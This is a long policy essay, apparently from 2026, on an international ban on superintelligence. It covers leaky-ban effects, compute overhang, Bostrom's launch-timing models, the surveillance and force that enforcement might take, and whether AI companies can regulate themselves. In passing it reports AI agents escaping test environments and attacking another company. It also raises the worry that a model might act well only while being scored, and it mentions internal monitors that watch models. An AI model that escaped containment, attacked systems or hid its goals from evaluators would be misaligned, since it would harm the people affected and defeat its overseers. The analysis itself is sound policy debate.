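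Manheim concluded afterwards that the two sides mostly shared the same values but made different predictions. People who expected AI to be easy to control opposed a pause. He thought most of those who expected it to be hard were open to evidence that particular systems were safe. Predictions about control matter a lot in the test because a leaky ban does the most relative harm when careful developers would have succeeded.

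*AI pause will likely backfire* (Belrose, 2023) lists the likely consequences of a pause in one or more Western countries, because Belrose thought a worldwide pause was very unlikely and that enforcing one would risk permanent tyranny. Some of the facts she relied on have since changed.

### Careful developers stop first

Belrose predicted that the researchers who cared least about safety would take jobs, perhaps remotely, with laboratories in countries without a pause, and that illegal laboratories would rent computing abroad. The second prediction was realistic, since Chinese companies now do something similar in Southeast Asia because of American export controls. The companies most worried about safety would also be the most likely to obey. In the test, all of this raises the chance of disaster if somebody builds a superintelligence.

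Supporters of a ban can reply that the gap between careful and careless developers may be small. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a country puts the chance of extinction at 50% if it builds superintelligence first and 60% if its rival does. If the chance that somebody builds it is 90% without a ban, a ban that left only the rival would lower the risk if it cut that chance below 75%. Supporters can also point out that the companies that would obey include OpenAI, whose agents attacked Hugging Face. And developers with no open competitors might feel able to work more slowly and carefully, unless they feared other hidden projects.

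The objection is strongest when a country with a small lead halts alone. Alexander describes a "surgical pause", in which the West stops just before AI becomes dangerous and resumes just before China catches up. If China were two years behind, the pause could last almost two years. But in 2026 the gap between leading developers is a few months, so a surgical pause would be very short unless the rival agreed to stop too or lost its supply of chips.

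Carlsmith also thinks people worried about AI safety have been too reluctant to admit that restraint by democracies could help authoritarian governments gain permanent dominance. Such dominance would also be an existential disaster, so a fair use of the test has to include the risk of it.

### Secrecy ends outside scrutiny

Outsiders can't test the models of a laboratory they don't know exists. METR estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but no outsider could do that for a hidden project or point out a mistake in its safety work. A ban with an exemption for national security could have a similar effect by moving research from companies to the military, where the public would learn less about it.

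It is easy to exaggerate how much scrutiny a ban would end. The public did not learn how serious the escapes of OpenAI's agents were until three months after they began. Secrecy would also slow a project down. Hiding a project therefore makes it less likely to succeed but more likely to cause disaster if it does, and whether the overall risk rises or falls depends on the product of those two probabilities. The drafters of a ban could leave out the military exemption, but governments might then refuse to sign.

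### Safety research loses the models it studies

Belrose argued that a halt would slow safety research by limiting researchers to old models. She thought they learn to control AI by watching a system misbehave, correcting it and checking the result. As evidence, she pointed to the years before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, when safety researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study. They relied on theory, philosophical argument and toy experiments, and in her judgment they learned very little. She also expected governments to require approval for safety research that might make AI more capable, which would slow it further.

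By her argument, a ban in 2023 would have left researchers stuck with GPT-4. A ban today would leave them with models that can hack into computers and speed up AI research, and the draft agreement would let companies keep running those models. If Amodei is right that people understand about 3% of what happens inside existing systems, researchers have also learned only a fraction of what they could from them. The lack of newer models might therefore matter little for the first few years of a ban, but it would matter more as researchers ran out of useful experiments.

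The failures of 2026 support one half of Belrose's case and weaken the other. Researchers who had studied only GPT-4 would not have seen agents break out of a test and attack another company, so more capable models do reveal new problems. Belrose also found it hard to imagine how GPT-4 could be much better aligned and took this as a sign that the field was doing well, but OpenAI's later models were much harder to control.

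Her optimism also rested on what she called the white box argument. Developers can read and change every internal number in an AI model, which nobody can do with a human brain. She expected training to remove a secret plan to kill people, because training favours whatever scores well and such a plan would not improve the scores. Her critics replied that a model might learn to say what people want to hear while keeping different goals. Training would not work against those goals if the model behaved well whenever anyone was scoring it.

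### A sudden jump when the ban ends

If chips keep improving during a ban on training, companies will be able to train far more powerful models as soon as the ban ends. Researchers use the term "overhang" for the gap between what AI can do and what the available hardware would allow. Belrose estimated its size from the price of computing performance, which had halved every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, the same money would buy 16 times as much computing after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. She considered sudden jumps the main source of danger from AI, because people would have little time to notice a fault in one system before a much more capable one arrived.

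Better training methods could make the jump far larger than better chips would. A source cited by Scher and colleagues estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls threefold a year. If that continued for ten years, new methods would be worth about a 59,000-fold increase in computing. If a ban slowed research to 22% of its old pace, the gain would be about 12-fold. Together with Belrose's 16-fold gain from chips, the total would be about 190-fold instead of nearly a million-fold. This is a strong reason for a long ban to cover research as well as training.

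Belrose noted that most proposals in 2023 ignored hardware, but the 2025 draft agreement would restrict research on AI chips and let its council cap their production. Companies would also have less reason to buy chips they couldn't use for training, although they would still need some to run existing models. A regulator could lift the ban in steps, but Belrose doubted that politicians would manage this carefully. She pointed out that even with a gradual release, the hardware that companies could legally use would improve faster than usual.

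There is little historical evidence on how large such jumps are. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* looks for cases where a technology leapt ahead after a restriction ended. Treaties limited the great powers' warships between the world wars, and naval tonnage figures seem to show an overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers. Warships take years to build, whereas a company with idle chips could start a training run within days.

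A large overhang could also keep a ban in place. Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, argues that governments would see the jump coming and extend the pause to avoid it, which would make the eventual jump larger. He mentions Germany's three-month moratorium on nuclear power in 2011, which became part of a plan to close every plant. He put the chance that society would delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed end date, at 10% to 50%. Barnett meant this estimate as a warning, but Manheim had been less hopeful about what restrictions could achieve, and Alexander reports that Barnett mostly persuaded him that a ten-year delay was possible.

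Some supporters of a pause want it to be long. Bensinger (2023), in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, says people are "radically unprepared on a technical level" for AI smarter than they are. The test would also favour a very long ban, because it counts only the disasters that superintelligence might cause, not what people lose by waiting.

### Bostrom's case for hurrying and then pausing

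The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* helped make the dangers of AI widely known, has tried to calculate the harm done by waiting. His paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers only people who are alive now. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence under human control could prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and ageing. He therefore compares building one to risky surgery for a fatal condition rather than to Russian roulette, the common comparison.

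His simplest model offers a choice between launching a superintelligence immediately and never launching one. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. When the chance of failure is *x*, launching gives a longer expected life if

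(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success raised life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the limit would be 33%.

A second model lets people wait while safety research lowers the risk. These are some of the waiting times that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives as best for people now alive:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
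|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The yearly falls in risk are relative, so a 10% fall takes a risk of 20% down to 18%, a gain of 2 percentage points. But in the model each person also has a 2.5% chance of dying during the year and missing an 80% chance of a very long life, a loss of 2 points. The gain and the loss almost cancel out, so the best wait is only eight months. Long waits make sense when the initial risk is high and safety research is slow but not too slow, because fast research soon makes the risk small and very slow research leaves people dying while they wait for little benefit.

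Bostrom then adds complications to the model. Caring less about the distant future generally lengthens the optimal wait, while expecting life to be much better after superintelligence shortens it. Old, sick and poor people have more to gain from an early launch than those who are young and comfortable. In the most elaborate versions, safety research speeds up greatly once AGI exists, because researchers can study the real system, and slows again after a year or so. The best plan is then usually to reach AGI quickly and pause for a few months or years before putting it into wide use. This puts Belrose's point about studying real models into mathematical form. But Bostrom assumes the burst of progress, and a developer could follow his plan only if it recognised when to stop.

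Bostrom's assumption about deaths also makes waiting look worse than it is. He assumes a constant 2.5% risk of death a year, which would kill 22% of people within ten years. Carlsmith uses the actual death rate of about 0.75% a year, which would kill about 7%. Putting 0.75% into Bostrom's formula, with an initial risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, lengthens the best wait from eight months to more than 11 years. The true best wait would be somewhat shorter, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, but it would still be many times Bostrom's eight months.

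The paper also leaves out future generations, who matter most in an argument about existential risk. Carlsmith calls ignoring them in this context "a morally glaring omission". Bostrom left them out deliberately, and wrote that he might never finish his planned analysis of how to minimise existential risk. Two decades earlier, Matthew Barnett recalls, Bostrom concluded that for utilitarians, lowering existential risk by one percentage point could justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

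Waiting also endangers humanity as a whole, because a war or an engineered pandemic could destroy it in the meantime. Carlsmith puts that risk at 0.1% a year and supposes that a safe superintelligence would remove it. Delay would then be worthwhile as long as each year of safety research lowered the danger from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points, or about 1 point if one also counts the people now alive who would die during the delay. He thinks researchers could easily manage this for several years, though perhaps not for decades. He also criticises supporters of a ban who would keep it until safety was almost certain, since safety research might slow so much that further waiting added more risk than it removed.

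Others think the danger of waiting is greater. Alexander put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%, but thought that without AI there was at least a 50% chance of death or severe decline within a century. A 50% risk over a century is about 0.7% a year. Even if all of that risk were existential, a year's delay would be worthwhile if the research done in that year cut the danger from AI by more than about 0.7 percentage points. So his figures support a fairly short pause, which he also favoured, more than they support hurrying.

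Bostrom does not recommend a policy, and his models assume that somebody can choose the launch date, which nobody could do under a leaky ban. He prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to do extra safety work, since this needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. He fears that a loosely enforced international ban would leave the work to uncooperative states and secret programmes, but he also thinks a strictly enforced ban would be more likely to become permanent, because AI development could not continue anywhere.

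## What enforcement would cost

Governments could reduce violations of a ban by watching more people and threatening violators with more force. Both measures would do harm, and a ban would also prevent some AI that would have been safe and useful.

### The police-state objection

In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Belrose objected to a worldwide pause because she thought the institutions enforcing it would make permanent global tyranny too likely. She referred readers to Matthew Barnett for the details.

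Matthew Barnett thinks a country that broke the ban and built advanced AI might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. Governments have repeatedly failed to get rid of tax havens, which offer much smaller gains. AI also keeps getting cheaper to build. Barnett suggested, based on an estimate of how much computing the human brain does, that 10^24 FLOP might eventually be enough to train a human-level system. In 2023 that much computing cost about $1 million, and the price has halved every two or three years since 1945. Better algorithms come largely from small experiments and published papers, which are hard to stop. Eventually almost anyone could build the forbidden AI, and governments could prevent it only by monitoring nearly the whole population. He quotes a scenario by Bostrom in which every citizen wears a tag around the neck that sends video and sound to government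 monitors.

He concluded that maintaining a ban for more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state, though he called this uncertain.

The conclusion depends on dangerous AI becoming cheap enough for anyone to build. If building it always takes thousands of chips, governments can monitor data centres and leave everyone else alone. Matthew Barnett himself mentions American nuclear power, where strict regulation has helped keep capacity roughly flat since 1990. Regulators did not have to spy on the public, because nobody can build a nuclear power station at home.

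How soon a home computer could train a dangerous model depends on the pace of research. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls between threefold and 60-fold a year. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published the draft agreement. MIRI's 2026 *Summary* of that agreement puts an H100 chip at three to ten times the capacity of most home computers. Suppose a home computer has a fifth of an H100's speed and a dangerous model takes 10^27 FLOP to train today. Running all year, the computer would perform about 2.5 × 10^21 operations, or 1/400,000 of the number needed. Better methods would close that gap in about 12 years at the threefold rate and in just over three at the 60-fold rate. If a ban slowed research to a fifth of its old pace, those times would grow to about 59 and 16 years,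 respectively.

Both sides expect that unrestricted research would eventually make limits on computing hard to enforce. Peter Barnett thinks the limits would probably become unworkable once a single consumer graphics chip could train a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers, and call such monitoring "certainly not morally desirable". They conclude that the research has to stop early, whereas Matthew Barnett concludes that nobody should attempt a long ban.

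But restricting research would mean policing scientists instead of home computers. Carlsmith finds tracking chips somewhat scary, and he thinks surveillance thorough enough to rule out secret work on algorithms "quickly becomes extremely scary in itself". A long ban could therefore avoid a police state only if fairly light policing of researchers kept progress slow. The policing would not have to catch everyone, since in the example above, slowing research by four-fifths would add 47 years at the threefold rate.

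### How the powers would grow

The people who debated a pause in 2023 had fairly modest powers in mind. According to *Pause For Thought*, they broadly agreed that governments would monitor high-performance chips at home and ban their export to countries that refused to take part. As smaller projects became dangerous, governments would need more. The table draws on proposals and precedents from Scher, Peter Barnett and MIRI:

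| What a dangerous project needs | Powers that governments would want | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of chips | Count data centres, track chips, station inspectors | Nuclear inspections and arms-control treaties |
| A few dozen chips | Search small sites at short notice, watch internet traffic for hidden training runs | Chemical weapons inspections, for the searches |
| A new method, tested on a few chips | Approve research plans, review papers before publication, monitor researchers' devices | Nuclear secrecy and patent law, for the papers |
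| An ordinary computer | Restrict or redesign consumer chips | Software locks on films and music |

Inspecting large data centres would be the least novel of these measures. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust, and international inspectors already use cameras and sensors to watch nuclear facilities around the clock. Peter Barnett would go a little further and require every new AI chip to verify its location before it will work. He would also have governments limit direct chip sales to small buyers, who could rent computing power instead.

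The draft agreement would leave clusters of up to sixteen H100s unmonitored, which is about what a well-funded university laboratory owns. If developers learned to spread a large training run over many such clusters, governments could ask internet providers to look for the traffic between them. Governments could also lower the limit, but that would bring inspectors into more ordinary places, such as university laboratories.

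Prior review of research has some basis in American law. The government can block publication of a patent application on national security grounds under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, and another rule goes further by treating nuclear weapons designs as secret from the moment they are created. Universities also review experiments on people before the experiments begin. Scher proposes that organisations and researchers likely to break the ban should register their plans in advance and submit their results before publishing them. He would also put monitoring software on their work devices. Many employers already do this, but he acknowledges that letting outside inspectors oversee the software would be new. If monitoring failed, researchers might have to work in secure rooms without their phones.

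Most people subject to nuclear secrecy or workplace monitoring accepted the rules when they took the job. An AI ban would impose such rules on people who took their jobs without agreeing to them. Scher's estimate is tens of thousands of researchers, but the range behind it runs from a few thousand to tens of millions, depending on whether it includes all software engineers and chip company staff. Monitoring would resemble nuclear secrecy if it covered a few thousand specialists, but would come close to what Matthew Barnett fears if it covered every programmer.

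Governments could also offer researchers something in return. MIRI cites the International Science and Technology Center, which gave Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work as an alternative to developing weapons.

Surveillance would expand suddenly if somebody trained a dangerous model before the ban began. Peter Barnett writes that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it. The best open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and nobody knows how to prove that every copy of a model is gone. Inspectors would then have to monitor the use of AI as well as its training, perhaps with software that read people's conversations. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help to develop a harmful one. Some current models may already qualify, given METR's findings on how much AI speeds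 up research at Anthropic, so monitoring training alone may no longer be enough.

Kokotajlo's plan for a slowdown would affect home computers only if consumer hardware seemed likely to grow to about twice its present level. Governments might then cap its production or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they could not train AI. Several readers called the plan's tracking of AI chips a "global panopticon". Alexander replied in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that the tracking is meant to keep the United States and China from cheating. He recalled a story about a Washington insider who would propose an obvious set of rules and then hear people from Silicon Valley insist that enforcing them would take a world dictatorship.

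Alexander is right about data-centre chips, which very few people own. Redesigning home computers would be much more intrusive. Graphics and AI both depend on multiplying large grids of numbers, so a manufacturer would struggle to disable AI without damaging graphics. Software locks might not work either, because people have often broken them.

### Abuse of the powers

Supporters of a ban admit that these powers are dangerous. Scher warns that, without adequate safeguards, bad actors could use them for political repression and to suppress legitimate research. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement creates some risk of authoritarianism, but argue that the present course creates more, because if a private company built a superintelligence it could control, perhaps one to ten people would hold unrivalled power. This is a good reason to fear the present course, but it applies only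 if somebody can control a superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues doubt anyone could do soon. It also leaves open how likely governments are to abuse a ban.

The proposed agreement's safeguards include narrow powers, transparency and shared international control. But national agencies would do much of the enforcement, and one of the two leading members would be China, which could use interviews and monitoring software against dissidents. The Chinese government already has ways to target dissidents, so the agreement would probably change more in the United States, where researchers could lose legal protections.

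Carlsmith is more concerned about what happens when governments start to approve advanced AI again. An aviation regulator can certify aircraft without building any, but rival countries would hesitate to show their AI secrets to an international regulator whose staff might pass them on. He therefore expects pressure to combine the work in one joint project or to let one country dominate, and either could concentrate a dangerous amount of power. A complete halt avoids this problem while it lasts.

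### The use of force

Yudkowsky's 2023 article *Pausing AI developments isn't enough* contains the best-known call for force. He wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement was building a banned computing cluster. He also wanted governments to say openly that preventing extinction by AI mattered more than preventing a full nuclear exchange. He later explained that he had not proposed nuclear strikes, but that he thought governments should be willing to destroy such a data centre even if it belonged to a nuclear power.

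The draft agreement is more restrained, since outside emergencies it would allow force only after milder measures had failed. MIRI argues the agreement would make war less likely. A government that believed a rival's data centre might kill everyone could attack it with or without a treaty, but the agreement would let that government demand an explanation within five days and request an inspection. A country withdrawing from the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice and let the others make sure it could not go on to build a superintelligence. Peter Barnett thinks the threat of force would be believable, because leaders frightened enough to stop their own country's AI would probably be willing to stop other countries' too.

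A credible threat might never have to be carried out, at least against a small country. Yudkowsky cites as a precedent Israel's 1981 air strike on Osirak, an unfinished reactor in Iraq, but Iraq, unlike China and the United States, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Carlsmith warns that a war between great powers could itself threaten humanity's whole future, especially once AI has produced more destructive weapons.

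Matthew Barnett compares supporters of drastic action on AI to Bertrand Russell, a philosopher known for his pacifism. Between 1945 and 1948, Russell argued for threatening Moscow with a nuclear strike unless it accepted a world government, because he thought nuclear annihilation would otherwise follow. It didn't, and Russell changed his mind. The story is a good warning against risking war because of a forecast, but it is weaker evidence that the forecast was unreasonable, since Browne may be right that the world avoided annihilation partly by luck.

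As a rough calculation, suppose a government's strike on a suspected AI project has a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war that kills half of the world's 8 billion people. The average loss is 200 million lives, so the strike saves lives on average only if it prevents more than a 2.5% chance of extinction. Yudkowsky would put the danger from an advanced AI project far higher than that. But if the intelligence about the site has only a 25% chance of being right, a real project there would have to carry more than a 10% chance of extinction to meet the same threshold.

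The United States and Britain made such a mistake in 2003, when they invaded Iraq over weapons that did not exist. Under the draft agreement, the attacker would itself judge the evidence, and the council would review the attack only afterwards.

Even without a ban, frightened governments could start a war by attacking one another's data centres. Carlsmith discusses a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues in which rival countries restrain each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage. He thinks this would be dangerously unstable, since it would work only until one side developed good defences. A treaty could reduce that problem by requiring members to put approved data centres where others could easily attack them if the agreement broke down, but the Pentagon seems very unlikely to accept this for its own computers.

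### Medicine and science

The draft agreement would spare existing AI and most narrow systems for medicine, science and industry. The American bill, read literally, could mean giving up far more.

Some of the most useful medical AI is narrow, so a ban on superintelligence would not affect it. In June 2025 the company Insilico Medicine published results from a trial of rentosertib, a drug it had discovered and designed with the help of AI to treat a fatal lung disease. After 12 weeks, patients who took 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The trial had only 71 patients, so the drug still needs larger trials.

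The limits on training would affect some narrow models, however. EvolutionaryScale's protein-design model ESM3, described in *Science* in January 2025, took 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to train. That is just above the draft agreement's limit, so the company would have needed an exemption. The Technical Body might well have granted one, because a model trained on proteins is unlikely to take over the world, but applying would have taken time and exposed the company's methods to inspectors.

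A ban would harm science most by preventing better general models. If governments had adopted the draft agreement when it appeared in November 2025, companies could not have trained the leading models of 2026, and mathematicians would probably still lack the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that AI helped to find in November 2026. The agents that attacked Hugging Face might not have existed either. A ban adopted now would preserve the abilities of 2026 but rule out those of later models, which nobody can list in advance.

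Aguirre hopes that narrow tools could supply many of the benefits of general models. Carlsmith expects a greater loss than such plans suggest, and he is probably right, because choosing a good research question often requires combining knowledge from several fields, which a general model can do and a protein model can't. Medicine would lose less from a short pause than mathematics would, because doctors have to follow patients for months or years to find out whether a drug works, while a computer can check a proof in hours.

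Scher and colleagues also accept that their agreement would hurt industry and financial markets and would give up the American lead in AI. Peter Barnett expects the most visible downsides of a halt to grow with time, as people come to depend on AI and investors spend more on the assumption that it will keep improving.

### Counting future generations

How much these losses matter depends partly on whether people who are not yet born count. Suppose a superintelligence built today has a 20% chance of killing everyone and otherwise prevents all deaths from then on. A ten-year halt would cut the danger to 15%, but about 60 million people die each year, so 600 million of the 8 billion now alive would die while they waited. Suppose also that 100 billion people, roughly as many as have ever lived, will be born later if humanity survives. The average results are:

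| | Build now | Build after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive who survive | 6.4 billion | 6.3 billion |
| Future people who get to live | 80 billion | 85 billion |

Someone who counts only people now alive should slightly prefer to build at once, while someone who counts future people equally should strongly prefer the halt, which would gain 5 billion future people but lose about 100 million living ones. These figures are invented, but counting future people often reverses the preference because there could be so many of them.

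Matthew Barnett objects that this kind of reasoning treats people now alive as replaceable. He also doubts that a civilisation would be just as valuable after a very long delay. He argues that people who worry that AI will not share human values should remember that human values could change too. His objection is serious if the delay lasts thousands of years, but weak if it lasts only ten years.

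Giving weight to future people also makes a permanent tyranny count as far worse, because they would have to live under it. In the example, if the halt had more than about a 6% chance of causing a permanent tyranny as bad as extinction, the gain for future people would disappear. Delays to medical treatments hardly affect that result. Anyone who supports a ban for the sake of future generations has more reason to worry about who would hold the surveillance powers, and for how long, than about delayed cures.

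Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies and adding sunset clauses, which would end the enforcement powers on a fixed date unless governments renewed them. Sunset clauses would make permanent tyranny less likely, but the ban might then expire before anyone had learned to control a superintelligence.

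## Can AI companies be trusted to restrain themselves?

Governments would need these powers less if AI companies stopped on their own whenever the danger became too great. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some of their work for safety reasons, and their chief executives asked the whole industry to slow down, but the two companies kept competing to release better models.

### Why self-regulation might work

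Self-regulation means that companies write and enforce their own safety rules. The best argument for it is that the companies know far more about their systems than anyone else does. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company runs detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each word or part of a word, and that pass anything suspicious on for more thorough automated investigation. No government agency can monitor a model in training that closely.

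Companies can also act faster than legislatures. OpenAI concluded on 7 August 2026 that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and by 18 August it required monitoring whenever anyone ran the model with tools. The American bill to ban superintelligence took weeks just to get from announcement to text. A company's rules also apply to all its staff, whether they work in London or California, while governments would need a treaty to apply the same rules across borders.

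Accidents also hurt the company that causes them. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the work it monitored. The attack on Hugging Face also led to a Senate investigation, and in November California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped from test environments, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

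All of this gives a company good reason to prevent accidents it would survive. But nobody could sue after human extinction, so the company would have much the same reason to prevent that only if its managers thought extinction was a realistic possibility.

### What a company gains by hurrying

A company keeps most of the profit from moving fast, while other people would bear most of the cost of a catastrophe. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing trillion-dollar share offerings. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion can earn an extra $2 billion by releasing a model a month early, and that skipping the last month of safety work adds a 0.01% chance of extinction. Shareholders can lose no more than the company is worth, so the added risk costs them an average of $100 million, and they come out $1.9 billion ahead. If each of 8 billion lives counts for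 only $1 million, the average loss to everyone is

0.0001 × (8 × 10^9) × $10^6 = $800 billion.

With these invented figures, shareholders benefit from hurrying as long as it adds less than a one in 500 chance of extinction. Humanity benefits only if the added chance is below one in 4 million, ignoring what customers gain from having the model sooner.

The people who run an AI company would also die if its AI caused human extinction. This should restrain anyone who believes in the danger, but not someone who thinks it is negligible. People who stand to become very rich if the danger is negligible have a reason to think it is. Competition also makes it more likely that at least one company will be optimistic enough to go ahead. Suppose five companies honestly try to judge whether a step is safe, and each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly deciding that it is. The chance that at least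 one goes ahead is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%.

A company that stops alone loses customers, researchers and investors to those that continue. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It reasoned that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. Belrose used much the same argument against a pause in Western countries. The argument is reasonable, but every company can make it, and if they all do, none of them will stop.

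Reputation is a weaker restraint than it looks, because the public tends to blame a whole industry for one company's disaster. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. Each company can therefore save money on safety and leave its competitors to share the damage.

Many employees of AI companies own shares, which gives them a financial reason not to object when their company takes risks. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. At the time, staff were waiting to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. They had other reasons to want him back, including loyalty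 and the board's failure to explain itself, but the episode showed how hard it is for a board to overrule a chief executive when the staff's wealth depends on the company's growth.

Shares can also discourage former employees from speaking out. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and so risked losing shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the condition after journalists reported it.

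Staff can still slow a company down. In September 2026, OpenAI held back a new model because its own researchers had raised concerns, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). Earlier that month, resignations and public warnings by former researchers had put pressure on the company.

### Whether the industry's doubts can be trusted

Money can also influence what people say or believe about the danger. In the 1950s, American tobacco companies began paying for research and publicity that sustained doubt about whether smoking caused cancer. This doubt was enough to delay regulation, even without proof that cigarettes were safe. AI companies could use the same method with more success. Independent doctors could count the deaths of smokers, but nobody can study a superintelligence that does not exist, and only the companies can fully examine the newest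 models.

In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy surveyed people's reasons for dismissing the danger from AI and compared them with scepticism about other scientific findings. Some of the sceptics he cites, such as the novelist Cory Doctorow, had no AI company to protect. Older AI researchers also remembered grand predictions that had failed and the funding cuts that followed, which gave them reason to distrust talk of superintelligence even if nobody paid them to.

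A person's motive for making a claim is a reason to check it, but does not make it false. Yann LeCun runs an AI company, but his argument that gradual progress leaves time to fix faults could still be right. Statements a company makes against its own interest deserve more weight. OpenAI gained nothing obvious from disclosing that its agents had escaped, or from its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calling for "extreme caution".

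Unlike the tobacco industry, the leading AI companies have mostly not denied the danger of their products, and several of their chief executives talk openly about it. They may not need to deny it if they can persuade the public that they have it under control. The American chemical industry once tried to reassure the public in this way, and researchers have measured how well it worked.

### What happened in the chemical industry

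In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's main trade association responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices. Companies had to keep reducing waste, but the codes did not specify by how much. Each company graded its own progress once a year and sent the association the result, signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check it, and the association had not expelled any member for failing to comply.

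*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme reduced pollution. It used data on the toxic emissions that 3,606 American chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, reported to the government from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the companies belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. These members were mostly large and owned about a third of the plants.

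Pounds of emissions alone would have been misleading, because some chemicals are far more dangerous than others. King and Lenox therefore weighted each of 246 chemicals by how small a spill the law required a company to report. The limit is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then estimated what a typical plant of the same size, making the same kind of product, would emit in that year:

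relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions.

They averaged these scores for each company, giving larger plants more weight, and compared how fast members and non-members improved from one year to the next.

The companies that joined tended to be well known and to pollute more than others of their size and type. In the main comparison, members then improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox compared each company only with its own earlier record, the difference was no longer statistically significant, largely because few companies joined or left during the study. They therefore hesitated to say the programme had done harm, but they found no evidence that it had helped members improve.

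The whole industry's emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade. After 1990 the non-members began improving faster than before, while the members kept improving at about the same rate. Anyone who looked only at the members would probably have thought the programme a success. King and Lenox suggest that membership may have shielded companies from public pressure and directed it at those that had not joined.

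Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, or made the easiest cuts before 1990, which could explain the result. The study did not measure accidents, which the programme might have prevented and which are a closer parallel than emissions to a loss of control over AI.

King and Lenox explain the result by saying that the chemical companies set out to protect their shared reputation rather than the rivers and air they were polluting. A fishing village that limits its catch has to protect the fish, but a trade association can help its members by improving what the public thinks of them. The explanation applies equally well to AI, because a company can improve its reputation with long safety reports and open letters whether or not its models become safer.

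The nuclear industry seems to have done better. American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. King and Lenox cite a study in which Joseph Rees credits the institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The institute twice gave its assessment of a plant to the government's nuclear regulator, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The industry also had few companies, and government regulation limited competition among them. AI has few leading companies too, but they compete fiercely, and no American regulator can shut down their training runs.

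King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation probably needs penalties from "informed outsiders". Cunningham (1994) had already found in *Policing Pollution* that Responsible Care suffered from collective action problems. By 2002, Responsible Care had added a compulsory security programme that outsiders verified, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King writes in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that the more effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation.

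### The companies' record in 2026

The companies' halts in 2026 were real, but all of them were short or partial:

| When | Company | What it halted | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the July incidents | Anthropic | Outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and some higher-risk training | Most training had resumed by 1 September |
| By 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models, for two weeks | Its largest planned run stayed on hold |
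| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Work resumed after OpenAI closed a security gap |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November |

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. It has produced much of the recent progress in AI agents, so halting it for even two weeks delays further progress.

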